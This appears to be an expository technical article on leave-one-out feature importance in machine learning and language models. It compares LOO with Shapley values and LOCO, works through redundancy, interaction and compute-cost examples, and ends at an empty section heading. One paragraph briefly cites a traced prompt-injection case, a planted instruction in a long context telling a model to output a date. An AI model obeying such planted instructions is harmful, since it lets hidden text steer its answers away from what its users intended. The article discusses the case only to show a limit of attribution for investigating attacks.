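# Leave-one-out feature importance as the reference for judging cheaper attribution methods

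## What leave-one-out importance measures and why it became a reference

Leave-one-out (LOO) importance measures how much one feature, or part of the input, matters to a machine-learning model's output. A researcher runs the model on the complete input, runs it again without that feature, and subtracts the second result from the first. A feature can be a word in a film review, a patch of a photograph, a column in a table of patient records, or a sentence in a document given to a chatbot. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its importance to one output, and LOO is one of the simplest such methods.

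LOO is also slow, because it takes a forward pass (one run of the model on one input) for every feature, plus one for the complete input. Researchers have built many faster methods. Many of these use gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature's value changes slightly, and one forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all features. Other methods take importance from quantities inside the model, or from a smaller, faster model. Each method ranks the features, but nobody can tell from the ranking alone whether it is good, so researchers often compare it with the LOO scores.

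### The score

Write $x$ for an input with $n$ features and $x_{-i}$ for the same input without feature $i$. Write $f$ for the output measure, meaning whatever single number the researcher takes from the model's output, such as the probability of a diagnosis. The LOO score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}).$$

A positive score means that the output measure falls when feature $i$ is removed, and a negative score means that it rises. A score near zero means that it hardly changes. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use "LOO value" for $f(x_{-i})$ alone. Since $f(x)$ is the same for every feature, the two conventions are interchangeable, but the feature with the highest score has the lowest LOO value.

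A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, as the output measure. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A value of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely responses.

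Now let $Q$ be the user's query, $C$ the context that comes with it, and $R$ the response that the model gave. Split the context into sources $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which are spans of text, usually sentences or paragraphs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, a system for approximating LOO scores cheaply, define the score of source $i$ as

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

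Both terms use the same answer $R$, which the model writes in the first run. The model then assigns a probability to $R$, first given the full context and then with one source removed. If it wrote a new answer each time, the researcher would have different texts and no obvious way to subtract one from another.

### An example with three sentences

Suppose a user gives a model three sentences of context and asks, "When did the museum open?" The model answers "1931". The log-probabilities below are invented and use natural logarithms.

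| Context in front of the response | Log-probability of "1931" | Probability | LOO score of the missing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | −0.40 | 0.67 | |
| Without $s_1$, "The museum opened in 1931." | −3.90 | 0.02 | 3.50 |
| Without $s_2$, "Its architect also designed the station." | −0.42 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Without $s_3$, "One guidebook gives the year as 1913." | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

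The first sentence scores $-0.40 - (-3.90) = 3.50$. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so removing the sentence makes the response about $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ times less likely. The sentence about the architect scores 0.02, so removing it changes the probability by only about 2%. The guidebook sentence scores −0.30 because removing it makes the model's answer, "1931", about 1.35 times more likely.

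A negative score means that a sentence made the model's answer less likely, whether or not that answer was true. If the model had answered "1913", the guidebook sentence would probably have had the large positive score and the correct sentence the negative one. Removing $s_1$ lowers the probability of the response "1931" to 2%, but that figure doesn't show whether the model would have written "1913" instead or said that it did not know.

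The 3.50 depends, too, on the other sentences present. If a fourth sentence repeated the opening year, removing $s_1$ alone might change very little.

### What the researcher still has to choose

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 attribution and feature-selection methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarize the measurements for each feature. LOO specifies only the third choice, because it removes each feature individually and takes the difference in the measured behaviour. Anyone using LOO must still choose how to remove features, which behaviour to measure, and how large a unit to remove.

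The unit left out can be a token, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Liaw and colleagues use tokens and note that their technique extends to any division of the prompt into parts. A paragraph's score can't in general be calculated from the scores of its sentences, so changing the unit changes what is measured.

A summed log-probability can drop more for a long response simply because the response has more tokens that can lose probability. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) therefore averages the drop over the tokens of a fixed answer, so a drop of 3.5 over ten tokens counts as 0.35. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, work mostly with classifiers and measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. This distance does not show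 whether removing a word raised or lowered the probability of a given class. If a two-class model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7, a word whose removal raises it to 0.9 and a word whose removal lowers it to 0.5 both score 0.2.

Some researchers discard the sign of the score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative LOO scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of the total, and treats a source as real support for the response only if its share is at least what an equal split would give it. In the museum example, the shares are about 99%, 1% and 0%. Only the first sentence passes, which seems right, but the guidebook sentence, which made the answer less likely, now gets the same label as the architect sentence, which had almost no effect. That may be harmless when the aim is to find support, but it would matter to someone looking for what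 confused the model.

Leave-one-out also requires a way to remove the feature. A sentence can be cut from a text, but removed pixels in an image must be replaced with some colour, and a model that expects twelve columns can't accept eleven. Researchers fill the gap with zeros, grey, or an average over values the feature might have taken, and the comparison differs slightly with each choice.

### Early studies of removal

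The idea is older than large language models. In *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008) explained a single prediction by assigning a contribution to each feature value. To calculate it, they compared the model's prediction with its prediction when that value is unknown. Their method treats the classifier as a black box.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did the same with photographs. To test whether an image classifier locates the object it names or relies on the surroundings, they slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. This produced a map of the regions the classifier depends on. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became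 "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car with lettering on it, the strongest signal in one of the network's upper layers came from the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to covering the wheel. An internal signal and a removal test could therefore highlight different parts of the same picture.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the approach to text. They erased words from film-review sentences and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. In the strongest of their three networks, "masterpiece" had the highest average score over the test sentences containing it. They focused particularly on negative scores, which they used to find out what misleads a model, for example a word of praise in an ironic or concessive sentence whose overall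 verdict is negative. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning the network did better without it. Their negative scores mark errors because they are based on the correct label, whereas the language-model score above is based on the model's own output, right or wrong.

Removing a feature from a fixed model's input is evidence about that model, while removing it and retraining is evidence about what the data offer to any model of that kind. The same paper illustrates the difference with an experiment in which Li and colleagues erased single numbers from the 50-number vectors that represent words. With one widely used set of vectors, they found that the 31st number dominated nearly every task. When they removed that number and trained the network again, the 26th number became dominant, and accuracy at tagging parts of speech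 went from 0.912 to 0.915. The task therefore did not require the 31st number, even though the first network had relied heavily on it.

Statisticians have a retraining measure with a confusingly similar name, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes it, for a variable $X_j$ and an outcome $Y$, as

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y) - \ell(\mu(X), Y)\right],$$

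where $\mu$ is the full model, $\mu_{-j}$ is a second model fitted without the variable, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The expectation runs over the whole population of cases, so LOCO differs from LOO in that respect as well: it has no score for the single prediction in front of the user.

### Why researchers measure other methods against it

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) calls it remarkable that so many researchers arrived at removal somewhat independently, and speculates that the psychology of explanation is the reason. Covert and colleagues connect the idea with Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule of scientific inference that attributes a difference in result between two cases to the only circumstance in which they differ. In LOO, the two cases are the input with and without one feature. The comparison gives a counterfactual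 about the actual model on the actual input, without assuming that the model is linear or that a simpler model imitates it well.

Rival measures are less direct. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the present input, and removing a word is not a tiny change. A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. For the museum question, this involves eight combinations of features, including the empty one. The user supplied only one of these, and LOO compares it with the three that lack exactly one feature. Attention weights, the numbers by which a network mixes information from different positions, have an uncertain relation to the output. Jain and Wallace examined this relation by comparing attention weights with gradients and LOO, which they chose because both have "known semantics", meaning that a reader can state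 what each number means.

Leave-one-out importance is also useful as a reference because its units are readable. A score of 3.50 can be converted to a factor of 33 without knowing the other scores, whereas an attention weight of 0.2 can't be converted into a change in the answer in the same way.

Another advantage of LOO is that it requires only the model's outputs, not its weights or internal activity, so in principle the same procedure applies to a decision tree and to a 70-billion-parameter language model. For language models, however, the score requires the probability of a given response, which a service that returns only text does not supply. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports running ContextCite, a removal method that also uses the model's token probabilities, on a local machine for this reason.

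LOO has few settings beyond the unit, the output measure and the means of removal, so two laboratories that agree on these and use the same model should get the same numbers up to rounding. ContextCite fits a simple model to the results of many random removals, so its users must also choose how many removals to make and how to fit the model, and a new random draw can shift the scores. Having few settings probably matters more for a reference than for an everyday tool, because a poor match with a reference that had many settings would be hard to interpret.

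Liu and colleagues call LOO perhaps the "simplest and most interpretable" notion of a source's importance, and they explicitly use it as a target. They note that much earlier work graded attribution methods by agreement with human annotations of which passages matter, whereas they grade by agreement with the large model's own LOO scores. This suits their purpose because a human annotator marks the sentence that supports an answer, and the model may have relied on another one. A perfect match with the LOO scores shows that a method can stand in for LOO, but not that LOO is a good measure of importance.

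### Reference standard and ground truth

A reference standard is the measurement researchers use to judge other measurements, while ground truth is the correct answer to the question they care about. LOO is ground truth for the question "how much would the probability of this response change if this sentence were missing?", because it computes that change. It may not be ground truth for what the model used or why it answered as it did. Jain and Wallace consider their own reference measures insufficient by themselves for interpreting a neural network.

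*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) shows a case where the gap is wide. The paper tests how well LOO scores, computed by removing passages, distinguish claims a model drew from the supplied passages from claims it had memorised in training. To label the claims, the researchers replaced a fact in the passages with a false variant and asked again. If the model repeated the false variant, they attributed the claim to the passages, and if it kept the original fact, they attributed the claim to memory. Across six models, separation ranged from 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

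The weak result is unsurprising given how the score is calculated. Suppose a model has memorized the museum's opening year and would answer "1931" with a probability of 0.6 on an empty context. If adding one sentence that states the year raises the probability to 0.9, the sentence's LOO score is $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41. This correctly measures how much the sentence raises the likelihood of the response, but the model would most likely have answered "1931" without it.

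## What mathematics shows about removing one feature at a time

A passage that states a fact can have a low LOO score because the model learned that fact in training or because a second passage also states it. An example with two features is enough to show how this duplication lowers the score and how it affects other measures.

Call the features A and B, and let $v(S)$ be the output measure when only the features in set $S$ are present. Suppose $v$ is 0 when both features are absent and 5 when both are present, so their total effect is 5. The scores then depend on what each feature does without the other.

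| How A and B produce the 5 | $v(A)$, $v(B)$ | LOO scores | Effect of adding each alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature suffices | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| The output requires both | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| The effects add | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

With two features, the LOO score of A is $v(AB) - v(B)$, which is A's contribution when it is added second. The effect of adding A alone is $v(A) - v(\emptyset)$, which is its contribution when it is added first. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two possible orders, so it is halfway between these two scores.

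When either of two features is enough to produce the output, both get a LOO score of 0, the same as a feature the model ignores. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces an answer back to passages in a long context. In one of its examples, the context contains a television series' release date and a planted instruction to output that same date. Removing either text may change little, because the other still leads to the answer. Someone investigating the attack with LOO alone could miss the planted instruction.

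Removing A and B together would reveal the duplication, because the output would fall by 5. But the researcher has to know which features to pair. A context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and testing all of them would still miss a fact that appears three times.

### Interactions between features

The three cases in the table differ in their interaction, which is the part of the joint effect left over after subtracting what each feature does alone:

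$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction is −5 when either feature suffices, 5 when the output requires both, and 0 when the effects add. The effect of adding A alone excludes the interaction, the LOO score of A includes all of it, and the Shapley value of A includes half.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) extends this to any number of features. The total effect is the sum of a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each set of two or more features. A feature's LOO score is its main effect plus every interaction that involves it, whereas the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

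This explains why LOO scores need not sum to the total effect. An interaction among three features is counted three times in the sum. In the table, the total effect is 5 in both cases, but the LOO scores sum to 0 when either feature suffices and to 10 when the output requires both. For two features, the sum of the LOO scores minus the total effect is exactly $I$, so one extra run with both features absent is enough to calculate the interaction. With more features, positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a sum that equals the total effect is only weak evidence that the effects add.

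Whether effects add also depends on the output measure. Suppose a response has probability 0.1 with neither source, 0.2 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.8 with both. In log-probabilities, the effects add exactly, because A always doubles the probability and B always quadruples it. In plain probabilities, adding A alone raises the probability by 0.1, but removing A from the full context lowers it by 0.4. Wang and colleagues define LOO with probabilities, while Liu and colleagues use log-probabilities, so the same two sources can interact under one definition but not the other.

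Inputs overlap in working systems too. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a model for a given task, compares LOO scores with Shapley values for the system's inputs. A model's name and its written description both identify the model, so each helps considerably on its own but adds less when the other is present. LOO scores obscure this overlap because they measure only the smaller contribution.

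*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case with three agents, each with its own role, whose reference contributions are 3, 11 and 0 and whose LOO scores are 0, 8 and 0. If the reference contributions are Shapley values and the third agent never contributes, then the first agent must be worth 6 alone, the second 14 alone, and the two together also 14. The second agent would then supply everything the first does, so the case seems to involve redundancy, although the paper presents it as a failure of LOO that occurs even without redundancy.

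The same paper leaves highly redundant workflows out of its standard evaluation, on the grounds that poor LOO results there would mostly reflect a limitation of LOO. That choice is reasonable, but it affects any comparison with LOO, because a method that divides credit between duplicates will probably match LOO more closely on inputs without duplicates.

### Necessity and sufficiency

LOO measures how necessary a feature is given everything else in the input, while adding only that feature measures how sufficient it is on its own. Neither measure is a complete description. For example, the sentences "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" are both necessary for concluding that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither is sufficient.

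The Shapley value mixes the two. It comes from cooperative game theory, which treats the features as players and $v$ as the value that each group of players can produce. Covert and colleagues show that LOO and the other removal-based methods they survey can be read as ways of allocating value to players.

*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives a definition that helps explain the identical values of 2.5. Every game $v$ on a set of players $N$ has a dual,

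$$\bar{v}(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S),$$

which is the value lost when the players in $S$ leave. The dual of the game in which either feature suffices is the game in which the output requires both. A feature's LOO score in one is the effect of adding it alone in the other. Its Shapley value is the same in both, because taking the dual only reverses the order in which players arrive, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. The tie is therefore not peculiar to two features. For any number of features, Shapley values alone cannot distinguish a game from its dual.

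### The Shapley formula and its cost

For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of other features. The bracket is the change in the output measure when feature $i$ joins that set, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The LOO score is the bracket in which $S$ contains all the other features. Its weight is $1/n$, which is only a tenth of the total when there are ten features.

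Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ features. Ten features require 1,024 runs and thirty require more than a billion, compared with 11 and 31 for leave-one-out. Researchers therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of subsets or feature orderings.

An option that needs less computation is to report both the LOO score and the effect of adding each feature alone, which takes at most $2n + 2$ runs. This pair of scores separates the three cases in the table, but it can still fail. Suppose there are three features and any two of them suffice to produce the full 5. Removing one feature changes nothing because two remain, and adding one alone also changes nothing. Both scores are therefore zero for every feature, while each Shapley value is 5/3. The Shapley values also count the step from one feature to two, which produces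 the whole 5 and which both simpler scores leave out.

### Which quantity deserves the name importance

Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, argue for using Shapley values in finance, where the features are parts of an investment process and the output is its performance. They want an attribution to account for the whole result, to have the correct baseline, to treat identical features identically, and never to lower a feature's share when its contributions rise. Leave-one-out meets all of these requirements except the first, and only the Shapley value meets all four.

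Accounting for the whole result matters when scores are used to divide something, such as the bonus payments Moehle and colleagues mention, because scores of 0 and 0 give no way to split a bonus pool. They also simulated a process with seven features, including five return forecasts and a limit on risk. LOO generally understated the features' contributions, because each feature made little difference when the other six were present, while adding each feature alone generally overstated them. The risk limit got no credit for reducing risk when they added it alone, since the benchmark portfolio was already low-risk.

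They also suggest that managers could consider dropping features with a negative attribution to profit. The Shapley value can mislead here, as figures from their own illustrative table show. The return is 5 with neither of two features, 12 with only the first, 8 with only the second, and 11 with both. The second feature's Shapley value is 1, the average of 3 and −1, so a manager following the rule would keep it. But its LOO score is −1, and dropping it would raise the return from 11 to 12.

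Redundancy causes a similar disagreement. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical models, either of which is worth 1, each get a Shapley value of ½, and concludes that Shapley values do not detect redundancy. Moehle and colleagues give the same split as an example of fairness. *MinShap* (2026) explains the difference by the task: feature attribution measures how much a feature contributes, while feature selection determines whether it is redundant once the others are available. Shapley values are a stable measure for attribution. Measures like LOCO, a relative of LOO that retrains the model, are suited to selection, though their estimates can be unstable.

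The dispute therefore seems to be largely about purpose. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit, while LOO directly measures what would happen without a feature. Averaging in other subsets can only move the answer away from that measurement.

### Correlated features

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) compares LOCO with Shapley values and recommends a modified LOCO for general use. The analysis uses squared prediction error and covers refitted models and whole populations, not single predictions.

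Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether the rules behind the Shapley value, which were designed for dividing winnings among players, suit statistical models. The Shapley value depends on how a feature performs in every submodel, including many that predict badly, and they see no reason to care about those. They also see no reason why importance should add up when features interact. They find a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 hard to interpret, whereas a LOCO score is the increase in prediction error from dropping the feature.

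Correlation is a problem for both measures. In a linear model where feature $X_1$ has coefficient $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_1 = \beta^2 \, \mathbb{E}\left[(X_1 - \nu_1)^2\right],$$

where $\nu_1$ is the best prediction of $X_1$ from the other features. The second factor shrinks as the other features predict $X_1$ better. Verdinelli and Wasserman work through four extreme cases with $d$ features, each with a variance of 1.

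| The outcome depends on | The features are | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| $X_1$ only | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| the other features only | independent | 0 | 0 |
| the other features only | identical | 0 | positive |

With $\beta = 5$ and ten identical features, the Shapley value of $X_1$ falls from 25 to 2.5, which could also lead a user to dismiss $X_1$. In the last row, $X_1$ gets credit although the outcome does not depend on it. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Williamson and Feng's argument that Shapley values address correlation because they assign the same positive value to two interchangeable predictors. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values do this but doubt that it solves the problem.

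Their modified LOCO divides the score by $\mathbb{E}[(X_1 - \nu_1)^2]$. In a linear model this gives $\beta^2$ unless the correlation is perfect, in which case the result is zero divided by zero. They think this is reasonable because the feature's importance can't be estimated from such data. In nonlinear models some distortion remains. In four simulated examples, the modified score usually did better than the Shapley value.

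Only part of this carries over to LOO on a fixed model. Suppose a model computes $3A + 2B$, and A and B are always equal in the data. On an input where both are 1, setting A or B to 0 gives LOO scores of 3 and 2 respectively. If a researcher instead drops either feature and refits, the new model uses 5 times the other feature and predicts just as well, so both LOCO scores are 0. Overlap in the function that the model computes lowers a fixed model's LOO scores, but correlation in the data does not by itself lower them. The arguments from clear meaning and low compute therefore apply to LOO, but the correction for correlation addresses a problem that comes from refitting.

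For a fixed model, the difficulty is that another model can make the same predictions on all the data but have a different LOO ranking. One such model computes $2A + 3B$, and its LOO scores put B ahead of A. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims a general theorem that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that some are nearly or exactly linear combinations of others. The core proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank the features differently. In the example, the LOO scores correctly describe each model's behaviour, but the ranking changes between models. This matters a great deal to someone using a model to learn about the world, though little to someone studying that particular model.

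### Do the impossibility theorems apply to leave-one-out?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a user who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model responds when a feature changes near its present value. The class includes SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

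The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. If the method is also linear, each feature in a model with no interactions gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks satisfy that last condition.

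Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, Bilodeau and colleagues construct one model with each behaviour. They then change how both models behave away from the present input until their scores match. Any test based on the scores must therefore give the same result for both models. This means that the test's sensitivity and specificity, its rates of correct results on the two behaviours, add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves.

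LOO is linear in this sense but not complete, because its scores of 0 and 0 do not add up to the total effect of 5, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. However, the models in the proof are sums of functions of single features. For such models, LOO gives exactly the same scores as a complete and linear method, provided that removing a feature means replacing it with values from the same baseline. LOO therefore fails on the same pairs of models when the question is about small changes.

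Suppose two models both output 5 for a loan applicant and 0 when an average credit score replaces the applicant's own. The LOO score is 5 for both, which correctly measures the effect of the replacement. But at the applicant's actual credit score, one model's output may still be rising while the other's has passed its peak and is falling, so the LOO score doesn't show whether a slightly higher credit score would help. This objection largely disappears when the feature is a sentence that is either present or absent, because no small change is possible.

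Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a clinical-trial analysis that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference can fail even when a feature is removed completely. For example, let $v(A) = -3$, $v(B) = 2$ and $v(AB) = 5$. The Shapley value of A is the average of −3 and 3, which is 0, but removing A lowers the output from 5 to 2.

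They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They prove that with enough runs this can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, as long as there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. It can take many runs. For ten watermark pixels, with a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. LOO also queries the model directly, but for a simpler question that takes far fewer runs.

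*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning one number to each feature cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features include a single correlated group. In the two-feature example, where either feature suffices, removing A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 5, and no two numbers can each be 0 and also sum to 5. Suppose a user predicts each drop by adding the scores of the removed features. The LOO scores are then exact for single removals but wrong by 5 for the joint removal. The Shapley values, 2.5 each, are exact for the joint removal but wrong by 2.5 for each single one. The absolute errors total 5 in both cases, and no other pair of scores gives a smaller total. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead. Here, a single score of 5 for the pair, counted only when both features are removed, describes all three removals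 exactly.

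## What exact scores cost, and what can be guaranteed for less

Leave-one-out needs far fewer runs than the Shapley value, but even a single run of a large language model takes a lot of compute, and a long prompt has many parts to remove. The total compute depends on the size of the model, the length of the context and how finely the researcher divides the context.

### Counting the operations

During a forward pass, a language model uses each of its parameters roughly once per token, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate that a model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations per token. Suppose the context has $n$ sources of $T$ tokens each. Removing one source leaves $T(n-1)$ tokens, and the researcher does this $n$ times, so the total is

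$$n \times 2P \times T(n-1) = 2PTn(n-1).$$

One pass over the whole context takes $2PTn$ operations, so all the LOO scores together cost as much as $n-1$ full passes.

One dataset that Liu and colleagues use is HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Their examples average about 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens. For a context of that size, one full pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes $2 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}249 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The 41 scores take 40 times as many, or about $7 \times 10^{15}$.

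The table extends the calculation to single tokens and to a context of 100,000 tokens with sentences of the same average length. The last column assumes a computer that sustains $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Context | Unit left out | Number of units | Operations for all LOO scores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,249 tokens | sentence | 41 | $7.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 seconds |
| 1,249 tokens | token | 1,249 | $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 4 minutes |
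| 100,000 tokens | sentence | about 3,280 | $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 13 hours |
| 100,000 tokens | token | 100,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 16 days |

Splitting the same context into more pieces increases computation roughly in proportion to their number. Lengthening the context increases computation faster, because there are more passes and each pass processes more tokens. The long context has 80 times as many tokens as the short one, but scoring its sentences takes about 6,600 times as many operations.

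These figures are rough. Liu and colleagues assume that all sources have the same length, and they leave out the first full pass because the model can record the probability of the response while writing it. They also leave out the query and response tokens, which every pass has to process again. That hardly matters for a one-word answer, but a 1,000-token response to the 41-sentence context would add about 80% to the total. The formula also treats the work per token as constant. In fact it rises with the length of the context, because each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the figures for 100,000 tokens are probably too low.

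The passes do not depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough machines can run them all at once. This shortens the wait without reducing the computation. (Measures that retrain the model, such as LOCO, need a training run in place of each pass.)

### Reusing the unchanged part of the context

About half of the operations in the formula are redundant. The usual kind of language model, an autoregressive transformer, computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every attention layer. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information passed on to them. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

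Removing the thirtieth sentence therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 29 exactly as they were. A program can store them during the first full pass and load them again, which engineers call key-value caching. Only the $n-i$ sources after source $i$ need new computation, and the total becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2PT(n-i) = PTn(n-1),$$

which is half the earlier count. For the 41 sentences, this is about $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations. In the museum example, removing the first sentence means recomputing the other two, while removing the third means recomputing only the question and the response.

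Reusing the stored keys and values of the sentences before the removed one leaves the scores the same apart from rounding, because the program would otherwise calculate the same numbers again. The keys and values of later sentences contain information from the removed sentence, so although reusing them would take very little computation, the result would no longer be a leave-one-out score.

Caching halves the computation but does not change how it grows. Liu and colleagues reduce it further with proxy models and hierarchical removal, which both give approximate scores without a proven limit on the error.

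### Removing a source gradually

No method can guarantee accurate scores from fewer than $n$ removals unless it assumes something about the model. In principle, the output without a particular sentence could be unrelated to the output on every other subset of the context, so a method that skips that run could be wrong by any amount. Liaw and colleagues make such a guarantee possible by assuming that the output changes smoothly enough as a source is gradually removed.

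Each source $i$ has a deletion weight $w_i$, where 0 keeps the source, 1 removes it, and values in between remove it partly. The output measure at weights $w$ is $\phi(w)$. Then $\phi(0)$ is its value for the full prompt, $\phi(e_i)$ is its value when only source $i$ is missing, and the LOO score is $\phi(0) - \phi(e_i)$.

Text can't be half present in a prompt, so the partial removal takes place inside the model. At each attention step, a position $t$ takes a weighted average of the value vectors $u_j$ from the positions it can attend to. Liaw and colleagues multiply the weight of every token by the part of it that remains:

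$$o_t(w) = \frac{\sum_j (1-w_j)\,\exp(a_{tj})\,u_j}{\sum_j (1-w_j)\,\exp(a_{tj})}.$$

Here $a_{tj}$ is the model's measure of how strongly position $t$ attends to position $j$, and tokens outside the context always have a deletion weight of 0. At least one of these tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, must be available at every step, or the denominator could reach zero.

Setting $w_i$ to 1 in every layer gives exactly the same result as running the model without token $i$, as long as the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. Cutting a sentence from the text gives every later token a lower position number, so the two kinds of removal can give different scores. Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to remove part of a source, and that some methods would not meet the assumption their guarantee relies on.

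With gradual weights, the output has a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of terms of increasing order. For a single source,

$$\phi(z e_i) = \phi(0) + a_1 z + a_2 z^2 + a_3 z^3 + \dots,$$

where $z$ is the deleted part of the source. Complete removal means $z = 1$, so the change in the output is the sum of all the coefficients. The gradient at the full prompt supplies only the first one, $a_1$.

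A small example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose one attention step gives 90% of its weight to a strong source and 10% to a weak one, and let $\phi$ be the strong source's share. Removing the strong source changes $\phi$ from 0.9 to 0, and removing the weak source changes it to 1. The order-$r$ coefficients are $-0.1 \times 0.9^r$ for the strong source and $0.9 \times 0.1^r$ for the weak one.

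| Source removed | True change in $\phi$ | Gradient only | Two orders | Four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.90 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Weak | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The two gradients are the same size, although removing the strong source has nine times the effect of removing the weak one. The strong source receives most of the attention even when little of it remains, so the output drops sharply only when the source is almost gone. Reaching 90% of the true change would take 22 orders of the Taylor expansion. For the weak source, the gradient alone is close to the true change.

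### When the gradient is zero

The gradient can also be zero for every source even when removing any one of them would change the output. For example, the function $\phi(w) = w^\top A w$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each source, has gradient $2Aw$. All the weights are zero at the full prompt, so the gradient is zero there too. But removing source $i$ changes the output by the diagonal entry $A_{ii}$, which can be any number.

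For two sources, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi(w) = -3w_1^2 + 2w_1w_2 - 2w_2^2.$$

The LOO scores are 3 and 2, but going by the gradient, neither source seems to matter. Deleting half of the first source lowers the output by only 0.75, a quarter of the drop from deleting all of it. The off-diagonal entry of 1 affects the output only when at least part of each source is missing.

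The missing information is in the second-order coefficients. A researcher could in principle calculate all of these and the higher-order ones, but order $r$ has $n^r$ coefficients because it includes the joint effects of different sources. A context of 1,249 tokens has about 1.6 million second-order coefficients and 1.9 billion third-order ones. Liaw and colleagues therefore use random directions to estimate only the sums they need.

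### The stability condition

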